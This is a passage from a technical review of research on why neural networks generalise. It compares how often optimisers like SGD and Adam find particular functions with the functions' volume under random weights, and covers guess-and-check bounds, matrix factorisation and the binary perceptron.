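| Digits with 20% random labels, SGD | 5.8% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The movie-review task used an LSTM, a type of network that reads text one word at a time, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It had 45,000 training reviews and 50 test reviews. Training was slow, so this comparison used only 2,200 networks. Many functions that training would find with more runs are therefore missing, so the low overlap is weak evidence of disagreement.

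The radar task had 301 training examples, each with 34 measurements of the ionosphere. Nearly every function that Adam found also came up in random sampling, but Adam never found functions that made up more than half of P_B. Adam's results were therefore more concentrated here than they would be if volume alone determined them, and they had fewer errors than the random samples.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, they compared Adam with EP estimates for a fully connected network and for convolutional networks, and again found a strong correlation. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the function with the fewest errors under both methods. This is a useful test because it changes the volumes and shows whether the training results change with them. In a smaller run with squared error, training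 and random sampling both gave the same single function more than 99% of the time.

### Changing the optimiser while the volumes stay fixed

P_B doesn't depend on the optimiser, so when changing the optimiser changes the results, volume cannot be the reason. Mingard and colleagues trained the digit network with cross-entropy under several settings:

| Optimiser | Batch size | Average test error |
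|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times as high | 512 | 2.14% |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

P_OPT correlated well with P_B for all four optimisers, yet the worst setting made 2.6 times as many errors as the best. Mingard and colleagues therefore separate two questions. Volume may explain why networks generalise at all, when nearly all the functions that fit the data are no better than guessing, but it doesn't explain why one way of training gives somewhat better results than another, which is usually what practitioners want to know.

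Some pairs of settings gave nearly the same distribution over functions. At batch size 128, Adam resembled Adagrad, and RMSprop resembled Adadelta. Adam with batches of 32 also matched RMSprop with batches of 128. Raising the learning rate offset the effect of a larger batch, mainly by restoring the probabilities of the most common functions. The effect of batch size also depended on the loss. With squared error, larger batches reduced the test error because training more often found a few functions with high volume and few errors.

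Training for longer brought the optimisers' probabilities closer to P_B. When Adam ran until it had completed 64 epochs with no training errors, its test error fell from 2.20% to about 1.74%, and the scatter around the volume prediction shrank. So the good match doesn't depend on stopping at the first perfect fit. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the extra epochs let the optimiser move towards its long-run average, as in the argument from statistical physics.

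More training data also improved the match. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, Adam's test error fell from 6.65% to 0.89%, and the correlation between P_OPT and P_B became much tighter. With 1,000 images and squared error, the functions found by random sampling accounted for only about 40% of Adagrad's runs. This fits the argument about strong bias. With more data, a few functions dominate the volume, and the optimiser has less influence on which function is found.

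### Randomising some of the labels

The clearest failure was in the experiment with 20% random labels, where training produced more than twice as many test errors as random sampling and the two methods found few of the same functions.

Sampling alone could in principle explain the low overlap, but not the errors. If both distributions spread over hundreds of millions of functions, two samples of 100,000 would have little in common even if the distributions were identical. An average error rate, however, doesn't depend on seeing any function twice. The small test set doesn't explain the errors either, because with the same number of test images and clean labels, training made slightly fewer errors than random sampling (2.64% against 3.22%).

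A simplified calculation shows how a moderate preference can have such a large effect. Suppose all 50 test images are equally hard and errors are independent. To raise the error rate from 5.8% to 13.4%, training must multiply the odds of an error on each image by about 2.5. This makes any given function with seven errors about 600 times more likely relative to the function with none, and there are about 100 million functions with seven errors. The function with no errors would make up 5% of random samples but only 0.08% of training runs.

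The same factor of 2.5 per image would matter less on an easier task. If a network almost never misclassifies most of the images, the odds of an error remain tiny even when multiplied by 2.5, and the most common function still dominates. With noisy labels, the volume of a function falls more slowly with each additional error, so the functions with many errors have a larger total volume. A small bias in the optimiser then has a large effect on how often training ends at one of them.

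### Is the Gaussian process a good stand-in for volume?

All the comparisons so far rely on a formula for infinitely wide networks, but the trained networks had finite width. If the formula is inaccurate at finite width, it could produce a false match or hide a true one. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it describes random networks of finite width well, but the direct check by Valle Pérez and colleagues used only ten images. Mingard and colleagues also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences between training and Bayesian sampling when they sampled finite networks directly.

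For the seven-input network, Mingard and colleagues could avoid the formula. They drew 10^10 random settings of the weights and kept those that labelled 32 training inputs correctly. They then compared how often each function, defined by its outputs on all 128 inputs, appeared in this sample with how often training found it. The two probabilities correlated and had a similar order of magnitude for all seven target functions tested. SGD with cross-entropy roughly doubled the probability of the most common functions, which is a small change on a logarithmic scale but can noticeably change the average error. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study of tanh networks, also reports a close match for seven-input networks.

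This is the best evidence that the match isn't an artefact of the formula, but it comes from a tiny network. Because some random draws had to fit the data, the target functions also had to be ones that random weights produce fairly often, and the bias is most helpful for those functions.

The check also showed that EP worked well for the simplest targets but severely underestimated the probabilities for more complex ones, while the squared-error formula did reasonably well. To correct for this on the larger datasets, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the EP estimates by a constant, which was 3.59 for the digits, 97 for the radar readings and 115,000 for the movie reviews. This leaves the ratios between the functions' probabilities unchanged, so the correlations are still informative. But it forces the totals to agree, so the match in absolute size is partly a result of the correction. EP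 may also distort the ratios, since its error seems to grow as functions become less probable.

On the digits, Mingard and colleagues found that trained networks matched the NNGP better than the neural tangent kernel (NTK). This adds to the puzzle of why the formula works, because gradient descent on very wide networks follows the NTK. Only 65.8% of the SGD runs found a function that appeared in 10^7 NTK samples, although the average errors were close, at 1.69% for the NTK and 1.88% for SGD. In the thesis, Mingard points to two functions that each came up in about 5% of SGD runs but had a probability of at most about 10^−5 under the NTK.

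Mingard and colleagues thought the infinitely small learning rate assumed by the NTK might be responsible. The thesis attributes the good match with the NNGP to learning that happens mostly in the last layer. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, the earlier layers of a very wide network stay close to where they started. Volume and optimiser probability agree when only the last layer is trained, as they do for linear models. If this explanation is right, the match should weaken in networks whose earlier layers change a lot during training.

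### How readers interpreted the results

In the comments on *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that many of the plots showed large departures from equality and that there was no statistical measure of fit. A strong correlation shows that the architecture matters, but showing that SGD matters little requires measuring the bias that remains after accounting for volume. After corresponding with Mingard and making a rough estimate, Wentworth accepted that the vast majority of the bias comes from volume, but noted that the evidence couldn't rule out a small contribution from SGD.

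In a later review of the post, Wentworth extended this conclusion to overparameterised optimisation in general. The experiments involve only neural networks, so they don't test the broader claim.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, took the results as strong evidence that the biases of neural networks come from the architecture more than from SGD. But he wondered whether this would hold at larger scale, because more gradient descent might make training look less like random search. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the claim, that real networks are samples from the Bayesian posterior, is "likely false", although they use it as a starting point.

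### Later comparisons on harder tasks

Mingard's thesis supports Hubinger's doubt. It describes a two-layer convolutional network with pooling, trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. The correlation between P_OPT and P_B was clearly weaker than for digits or clothes. The overall results were close, at 83.9% for random sampling and 85.3% for training. (The thesis labels these numbers as errors, but they are almost certainly accuracies, since guessing would get half the answers right.)

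The totals were similar, but the error rates on individual images differed widely. Random sampling misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. If the two distributions over functions were the same, the error rate on every image would be the same too. Mingard attributes the difference to feature learning, meaning that training changed what the earlier layers compute. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation is consistent with the reason given for the match in wide networks.

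A second follow-up used tanh networks with five layers, trained on digits with Adam. With a starting scale of σ_w = 1, trained networks and randomly sampled networks each misclassified less than 0.3% of the test images. At σ_w = 5, deep in the chaotic regime, randomly sampled networks misclassified 41.0% and trained networks 9.8%. No function came up twice in 100,000 samples at this scale, so Mingard compared error rates on individual images.

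In this case the optimiser did much better than volume predicts, but it did much worse with noisy labels. When the volumes are weakly biased, the optimiser can affect the result, but we can't tell from the bias whether it will do better or worse than volume predicts.

Mingard doesn't think the tanh result requires feature learning. A random sample from the Gaussian process is an average prediction plus random variation, and at large σ_w the variation often flips the predicted label. The average prediction alone would be wrong only about 10% of the time, close to the error rate of the trained networks. Training seems to strengthen the pattern in the data faster than the random part, so each trained network behaves more like an average of many random samples than a single sample.

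For the wide networks where the match is good, Mingard summarises the relationship as

log P_OPT(f|S) ≈ a · log P_B(f|S) + constant

where a is close to 1 but usually a little above it. If a is above 1, training exaggerates the differences in volume. With a = 1.2, for example, a function with 1,000 times the volume of another would come up about 4,000 times as often. The thesis also reports that large learning rates make training favour the most common functions more strongly than volume does, while at a very small learning rate, the ranking of functions stays close to their ranking by volume.

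Extending this formula to rare functions is risky. With a = 1.2, a volume ratio of 10^20 would become a probability ratio of 10^24, so volume would greatly overestimate how often training finds the smaller function. But in the main digit experiment, the functions too rare to appear in the random sample were more common in training than their volume predicts.

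## Comparing gradient descent with random sampling

Comparing probabilities function by function is feasible only for small test sets and fairly easy tasks. A simpler experiment compares the average performance on new data of two groups: random networks that fit the training data, and networks trained by gradient descent. If the two groups do about equally well, gradient descent may contribute little beyond finding weights that fit the training data.

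These experiments test the volume hypothesis, the claim that networks generalise because solutions that generalise well fill most of the low-loss part of weight space.

### Versions of the hypothesis

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed that the bias of neural networks may come from differences in volume between low-loss regions, with "good hypothesis classes occupying larger volumes". On this view, almost any method that reaches low training loss should generalise, because most of the low-loss parameter settings it could reach generalise well.

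Scherlis and Belrose consider the strongest version of the claim, that training samples from the Bayesian posterior, likely false. If it were true, the probability of ending at given weights would depend only on their loss and on the initialisation distribution. They show that this fails even in a simple bowl-shaped valley. Suppose the loss is ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²), which curves four times as sharply along θ₂ as along θ₁. The posterior is at most twice as wide along θ₁ as along θ₂. Gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks the spread by e^(−t) along θ₁ and by e^(−4t) along θ₂, where t is the training time. If the two spreads start equal, the spread along θ₁ is about 400 times the spread along θ₂ by t = 2, and the ratio keeps growing. Langevin dynamics would eventually correct this, but SGD's noise, unlike Langevin noise, is stronger in steep directions.

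This doesn't matter much if all the weights in the valley behave alike. Scherlis and Belrose therefore suggest a version that applies only between low-loss regions, in which the probability that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's volume, but the optimiser can favour some weights within it. The earlier example with a single weight violates even this version, since gradient descent reached one interval almost as often as another with ten times its volume. Whether real networks fit this version better has to be tested by experiment.

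Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis without reference to the optimiser. They say that the weights that generalise well have a large volume among all weights with zero training error. This could be true even if volume had no effect on which solution SGD finds. They also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation, because whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set. If the true labels were random, the solutions that generalise well would have a tiny volume in any architecture. They see the hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, which helps when the true function is simple.

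### What equal accuracy can show

Equal average accuracy is much weaker evidence than agreement between P_OPT and P_B. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to misclassify exactly ten of 100 test images, so two methods could both score 90% on every run without ever finding the same function. The earlier results on CIFAR-10 were a mild case of this, with similar averages but very different error rates on individual images.

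The reverse inference is safer. A clear gap in average accuracy shows that P_OPT and P_B aren't identical, because identical probabilities would give the same average accuracy. The logarithms of the two probabilities could still be strongly correlated, as in the earlier example of one simple function and 10^12 complex ones.

### Why guessing can generalise

Guess-and-check draws random weights until a network fits the training data. It accepts any network that fits, but the networks it finds can still generalise well.

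Suppose a random network fits the data with probability p. Guess-and-check then tries about 1/p functions before it stops, and it draws all of them without looking at the data. A function with an error rate above ε fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is less than e^(−εN). The chance that any of the 1/p functions has such an error rate and still fits is therefore at most e^(−εN)/p. If we want this chance to be at most δ, we can solve for the error rate:

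ε = [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / N

With p = 10^−6, 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (13.8 + 3.0)/1,000, so with 95% confidence the error on new data is at most about 1.7%. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula.

This calculation treats the number of guesses as fixed, although it is random and depends on the training data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved a rigorous version. They replace p with p̃, the probability that a single guess computes the target function, meaning the function that produced the labels. The bound becomes

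ε = [ln(1/p̃) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / N

which gives about 2.5% if p̃ is 10^−6.

The formulas also show when guess-and-check fails. If a network were equally likely to compute any labelling, each extra example with two possible labels would halve p. Then ln(1/p) would be 0.69N, and the error bound would stay above 69% however much data we had. But the target function always fits, so p can't fall below p̃. Once p levels off, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Guess-and-check therefore generalises from a reasonable amount of data if the target has a large enough function volume, as a simple target does in a network with a strong simplicity bias.

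Most of the fitting weights then generalise well. With p̃ = 10^−6 and 1,000 examples, a corollary by Buzaglo and colleagues implies that for more than 99% of training sets, less than 0.5% of the fitting volume belongs to functions with an error above 5%. With 2,000 examples, that share drops to about one in a million. An optimiser that generalised badly would have to be biased towards this small part of the fitting weights. The theorem doesn't rule that out, and AdamW did something similar when it memorised modular arithmetic before grokking.

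### Targets that a narrow network can compute

To use the bound, we need to know that p̃ isn't too small. Buzaglo and colleagues show this for targets that a much narrower network can compute. They call the narrow network the teacher and the large one the student. The two have the same depth, and each weight is equally likely to take any of Q values, including zero.

The student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's units and have zero weights from all the others. This fixes only some of the student's weights. Suppose the input has 20 numbers, the student has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, and the teacher has two hidden layers of five units. Five units in the student's first layer need the teacher's weights and biases, which fixes 5 × 21 = 105 numbers. Five units in the second layer need the teacher's weights from those five units,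 the teacher's biases, and zero weights from the other 995 units, which fixes 5 × 1,001 = 5,005. Doing the same for the output unit fixes another 1,001. The remaining weights can take any value, because nothing they affect reaches the output.

In total, 6,111 of about 1.02 million weights and biases are fixed, so p̃ is at least Q^(−6,111). The general formula is

ln(1/p̃) ≤ Σ (d*_l d_(l−1) + d*_l) ln Q

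where d_l is the student's width at layer l, d*_l is the teacher's, and the sum is over all layers after the input. The amount of data needed for a given error bound is therefore roughly proportional to 6,111 instead of 1.02 million. It falls further if each hidden unit has an additional scale factor, because setting that factor and the bias to zero switches the whole unit off. The number of fixed values in the example is then at most 4,132.

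It is hard to tell whether real tasks have such teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher would have to be for the bound to match the test error of two standard image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ResNet18, with an error of about 30%, the teacher would have an eighth of the channels in each layer, about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, with an error of 25%, it would have a twentieth, about 159,000 weights. These are still sizeable networks, so the explanation is possible, but nobody has shown that such teachers exist. Even if one does, training a narrow network directly might not find it.

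The argument is harder for continuous weights, because the exact copies of a teacher have zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, handle this by counting near-copies. Each copied weight can vary within a small interval, as long as the output changes by less than a tolerance. The surplus units get strongly negative biases, which keep their outputs at zero, so their outgoing weights are free. For a ReLU network of width W and depth D, and a target that a network of width w and depth d can compute, they prove an error bound of roughly

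wdWD / N

times constants and logarithmic terms. This grows in proportion to the width of the large network, whereas the number of weights grows with the square of the width. Unlike earlier results for deep networks, theirs also covers continuous weights with some corrupted training labels. But the bound then includes the share of corrupted labels multiplied by W, so for a network 1,000 units wide it is uninformative unless far fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

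Both theorems concern random weights and don't cover gradient descent. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that their learning rule is unrealistic and use it to isolate the part of generalisation that comes from the architecture.

### The dispute over small training sets

Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with several optimisers that don't use gradients, including guess-and-check and pattern search, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help. On small training sets, these methods reached a test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

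Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this parity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, an unusually wide range. Large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero. SGD then practically stops, often with the boundary between the classes still close to some training images.

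Peleg and Hein used SGD and guess-and-check to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks each, all of which correctly labelled 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check's accuracy stayed about the same, because rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change any label these networks assign. The function volumes therefore didn't change either, so volume can't explain SGD's improvement.

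When SGD started from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fit the training data perfectly, it improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The results were about as good as those from ordinary starting weights. SGD therefore moved from typical fitting weights to a part of the fitting region that random sampling rarely reaches. In the experiments with 10,000 digits, by contrast, longer training brought the optimiser's probabilities closer to the volumes. The effect of extra training seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on the amount of data.

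A second disagreement is about how to compare networks that all fit the data. Scaling up the weights of such a network lowers its loss, so raw loss is not a fair basis for comparison. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by a product of the sizes of the weight matrices, compared networks with similar normalised loss, and found that guess-and-check improved as networks got wider. Peleg and Hein argue that this normalisation treats wide and narrow networks differently. When they divided instead by an estimate of how fast the output can change with the input, the trend reversed. Because the result depends on the normalisation, they based their main conclusions on test accuracy.

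By that measure, width helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check. The probability that a random network fits the data also stayed about the same as width increased. Peleg and Hein found this for three types of network on digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and it made SGD worse or left it unchanged. On these small training sets, one could therefore have predicted from volume that depth wouldn't help SGD, but not that width would.

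The main limitation is the small amount of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images because the number of guesses needed rises exponentially with the number of images. A function that labels images by coin tosses would fit all 32 about once in four billion tries. With so few examples, many different functions still fit, so we expect the optimiser to have more influence than it does on larger training sets.

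### Cases where random sampling does better

Methods from physics, like the one used in the grokking study, can measure volumes without drawing random weights until some happen to fit the data, and their results suggest the opposite. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied networks with three or four layers of six or eight units, which had to tell apart two arms of a spiral given 20 training points on each arm. Networks trained with Adam classified 71–78% of new points correctly, depending on the network and the training time. Random weights with the same training loss would have averaged 83–87%.

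Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to other tasks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026). "Entropy" means the logarithm of volume. At each level of training loss, they found the test performance with the most volume and compared it with the average test performance of many training runs.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Weights with the most volume, compared with SGD |
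|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Generally higher accuracy |
| Electronic property of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly lower or similar test loss |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Strong advantage |

In the polymer experiment, only the last part of a pretrained language model was trained, so the result applies to a small network on top of fixed features.

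The advantage shrank as networks got wider. In tests on a version of the spiral task with numerical answers, with widths from 30 to 1,000, it had disappeared at 1,000. This comparison used Adam because SGD did much worse. The same trend appeared on house prices, digits and polymers.

Yang and colleagues conclude that solutions that generalise have more volume, and that this explains why ordinary training finds them. Their data support the claim about volume better than the explanation. If SGD reached weights in proportion to their volume, it would do as well as the weights with the most volume, but on most of these tasks it did worse. As in the grokking study, their volumes count all weights within fixed limits equally, which could account for part of the gap.

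### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They tested this on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Sets at the upper end of that range are far too large for guess-and-check. Each weight in their networks is either −1 or 1, so volume is a count of weight settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 settings.

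They counted these with the Wang-Landau method, on which Zhang and Yang and colleagues also relied. The method sorts all settings into cells according to how many training images and how many test images the network gets right. It then estimates the number of settings in each cell, g, with a random walk:

1. Start with g = 1 for every cell.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (typically three to nine) and find the cell of the resulting network.
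3. Accept the change with probability g(current cell)/g(new cell), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, keep the old weights.
4. Multiply g for the cell the walk is now in by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. Once the walk has visited all cells about equally often, replace f with its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose one cell contains 1,000 settings and another contains 10. At first, the walk spends most of its time in the large cell, so the estimate for that cell rises quickly and the walk becomes less likely to return to it. Visits even out when the estimate for the large cell is 100 times the estimate for the small one, which is the true ratio. The method can therefore compare volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude, but it is slow. The largest runs took almost a billion steps per walker and nearly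 four weeks, even though Pakman and colleagues limited them to networks with at most five training errors and a narrow range of test accuracies.

Among networks with no training errors, the number of settings falls off steeply on both sides of one test accuracy. A random fitting network almost certainly has an accuracy close to this peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with training on the same binary networks, using either all the images at each step (full-batch gradient descent) or small batches (SGD). These are the results for the smallest of three architectures, on digits and on Fashion-MNIST:

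| Task | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On digits, full-batch gradient descent beat random sampling by 30.2 percentage points with 30 images and by 13.5 with 600. SGD's lead fell from 27.4 points to 6.7. The gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30 for all three architectures, on both tasks and with both kinds of training. With more data, randomly sampled networks that fit the training images also varied less in accuracy.

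But with 600 images, training was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 points in every comparison. The gap shrank mostly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600, it grew in four of the twelve comparisons, though usually by less than the variation between training runs. The trend also depends on whether the gap is measured in points or as a ratio of errors. On digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. These results therefore don't show whether the gap would vanish with thousands of images. They also come from binary networks, and ordinary networks with continuous weights may behave differently.

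The amount of data doesn't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree either. Pakman and colleagues describe the experiments of Yang and colleagues as using many samples, but one used 40 data points and another 250 digits. With 300 digits, Pakman and colleagues still found that training beat random sampling by 6 to 17 points, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it did worse with 250.

Width may explain part of the difference. The digit network of Yang and colleagues had only 362 weights, while the smallest network of Pakman and colleagues had about 200 times as many. As networks got wider, Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of random sampling shrank, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD came to outperform it. In the data of Pakman and colleagues, doubling the width of the main hidden layer increased training's lead in eight of twelve comparisons. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues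 (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess-and-check gets worse with width in matrix factorisation. Gradient descent seems to improve relative to random sampling as networks get wider, although the studies differ on whether width helps, hurts or barely affects random sampling itself.

### How more data changes the volumes

Adding data can change which solutions have the largest volume. Fan and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured the volume of the low-loss region around each solution. This is a local volume, not a function volume.

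A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any 60 of them, so training on those 60 could in principle find it. It classifies 97.7% of new digits correctly, compared with 67.5% for a network trained on only 60. Fan and colleagues measured the region around each network using the loss on the 60 digits, and found that the region around the less accurate network was much larger. Good solutions exist even when data are scarce, but each has a relatively small volume around it, which may be why training rarely finds them.

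As Fan and colleagues added images, nearly all the regions shrank. Regions around networks trained on little data soon disappeared, because those networks misclassified the new images. The regions around better solutions also shrank, but they were then the largest left. If the total volumes change in the same way as the local ones, this could also explain why random sampling improves so much with more data.

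On image tasks, the largest distance one could move from a solution before the loss passed the threshold followed a power law:

r_max ∝ D^α

Here D is the number of training examples, and α was about −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the distance by about a third. Volume depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of weights, so in a network with 100,000 weights, the same reduction would shrink the volume by about 18,000 orders of magnitude.

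The pattern sometimes failed on a spiral classification task and on modular arithmetic, where training on a large dataset found solutions with smaller regions than training on an even larger one. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together have more volume than a few large ones, so training might still follow total volume. They didn't count the regions, and the differences in region size were no larger than the variation between training runs.

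## Where gradient descent and volume disagree

Comparisons of average accuracy can show that training and random sampling give different results, but rarely why. In simpler models, researchers have traced the difference to particular mechanisms. Each mechanism may be a counterexample to the second premise, that the optimiser's distortion varies much less than volume does.

Defenders of the premise can reply that these effects are small and decide the outcome only where volume weakly favours some functions over others. This would fit Pakman and colleagues' finding that SGD's lead over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. To judge the reply, we need to know how strong the volume bias is in each case.

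### Recovering a low-rank matrix

Suppose we want to recover a 5 × 5 matrix W* but know only 15 weighted sums of its 25 entries. Infinitely many matrices give the same 15 sums, so we can't identify W* without more information. Recovery becomes feasible if we also know that W* has low rank. In a rank-one matrix, for example, every row is a multiple of a single row, so nine numbers describe the whole matrix and 15 sums are generally enough to identify it.

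Matrix factorisation turns this into a problem of training a network. It writes the unknown matrix as a product,

W = W_d W_(d−1) … W_1

and adjusts the factors until W gives the right measurements. The number of factors, d, is the depth, and the size of the inner matrices, k, is the width. Some versions also apply a nonlinear function after each multiplication except the last. The width is at least 5, so the architecture allows W to have any rank. The test loss is the mean squared error on the ten independent combinations of entries that the measurements leave open.

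In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander and colleagues prove one theorem about guess-and-check in wide factorisations and another about deep ones. The width theorem covers activations that are antisymmetric, meaning σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh or no activation at all. The weights come from a symmetric distribution centred on zero, with the usual scaling by layer size. Guess-and-check accepts a draw when its training loss is below a fixed threshold ε_train. Then, as k grows without limit,

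P(test loss < ε | training loss < ε_train) − P(test loss < ε) → 0

In a very wide factorisation, a random matrix that fits the measurements is no more likely to be correct on the unmeasured combinations than one drawn without regard to the measurements. If the weights are normally distributed, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k as the width k grows.

The two-layer case shows why. As the layers get wider, the entries of W₂W₁ become normally distributed, like the outputs of other wide random networks. Different entries are uncorrelated, so they become independent in the limit. If the 25 entries are independent and have the same variance, knowing 15 combinations of them gives no information about the ten perpendicular combinations. With standard scaling and a true matrix of norm one, the expected test loss of guess-and-check tends to about 0.24, compared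 with about 0.04 for setting every unmeasured combination to zero.

Depth has the opposite effect. The depth theorem assumes no activation, a true matrix of rank one and norm one, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that their product always has norm one. It also assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the norm of every matrix of rank two or less (the restricted isometry property). Then the probability that guess-and-check finds a matrix with test loss above a constant times the threshold ε_train is of order 1/d, where d is the depth. As depth grows and the threshold shrinks, guess-and-check therefore finds a matrix with test loss close to zero with probability close to one.

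This happens because a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying many such matrices compounds the difference. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as the next, 20 layers would stretch it about 3,300 times as much. The product is then almost a rank-one matrix, whatever the data. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so under the isometry condition, two that give nearly the same measurements must be nearly equal.

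Gradient descent from small weights can find low-rank solutions in both wide and deep factorisations. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of singular values above zero. In an idealised two-layer linear network, a singular value s with target s* grows according to

ds/dt = 2s(s* − s)

Suppose all singular values start at 10^−6. One with a target of 1 reaches 0.5 at about t = 6.9. By then, one with a target of 0.1 has grown only to 4 × 10^−6. In matrix sensing, once a few large singular values fit the measurements, the gradient vanishes and the others stay near zero. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) shows that additional layers make small singular values grow even more slowly and large ones faster.

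The formal guarantee for gradient descent is narrower. Alexander and colleagues take it from an earlier result by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, which assumes two layers without an activation, very small starting weights and measurements that satisfy an isometry condition. Under these conditions, the probability that gradient descent reaches a low test loss tends to one as width grows.

The experiments used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, with eight trials per setting. In the width tests, Alexander and colleagues made 10^8 guesses per trial. Guess-and-check got worse as two-layer factorisations became wider, until it was no better than chance, while gradient descent did well at every width. In the depth tests, they kept the width at five, made 10^9 guesses per trial and tried up to ten layers. Guess-and-check improved with depth and approached gradient descent's performance.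 The same trends appeared with leaky ReLU, which the theorems don't cover, although gradient descent did less well in the width tests with this activation. When the true matrix had rank two and there were 22 measurements, gradient descent did worse at larger depths, where it tended to find matrices whose effective rank was too low.

At infinite width, a small region around a rank-one matrix has the same volume as an equal region around a full-rank matrix of the same norm, so volume does not favour low rank. This case is compatible with the defenders' reply, since the optimiser determines the outcome when the volumes are equal.

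The proof is compatible with the strong bias of very wide networks on handwritten digits because the inputs differ. In the proof, each column of W is a network's output on an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs are perpendicular, and with an antisymmetric activation a random network's outputs on them are uncorrelated. Images of digits overlap, so a random network's outputs on them are correlated, and the training labels do carry information about the test labels.

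The comparison also calls for caution because it uses different weight scales for the two methods. The theorem for guess-and-check keeps the scale of the weights fixed as the width k grows, whereas the guarantee for gradient descent requires the variance to shrink at least as fast as k^(−13.5). In the experiments, gradient descent started from weights about a thousand times smaller than those that guess-and-check drew. Function volume depends on the distribution of the weights, so making them very small changes it. If weights are drawn from a Gaussian with a tiny variance, almost all of the few draws that fit the data will have close to the smallest sum of squares that a fit allows. For a product of two matrices, the smallest sum of squares that can produce W is proportional to W's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), and minimising that norm favours low rank.

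So with matched distributions and sufficiently small weights, volume would favour low rank too. Guess-and-check would be infeasible there because fits would be too rare. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) recounts earlier work in which gradient descent with tiny steps and small initial weights also reached the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. The disagreement in wide factorisations therefore comes at least partly from the starting distribution rather than the optimiser.

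### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

The starting scale doesn't matter for the binary perceptron, a single unit whose n weights are each −1 or 1. The unit has to classify αn random patterns correctly, where α is the constraint density. This means that αn random weighted sums of its weights must all be non-negative. When n is large, solutions almost certainly exist if α is below about 0.833 and almost certainly don't if it is above.

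A typical solution is one drawn uniformly from all the solutions, which is what guess-and-check produces. Gong and Li (2026) proved in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* that typical solutions are isolated at every positive density α. More precisely, with probability at least 1 − e^(−c√n), all but a fraction e^(−c√n) of the solutions have no other solution within δn sign changes, where the positive constants c and δ depend on α but not on n.

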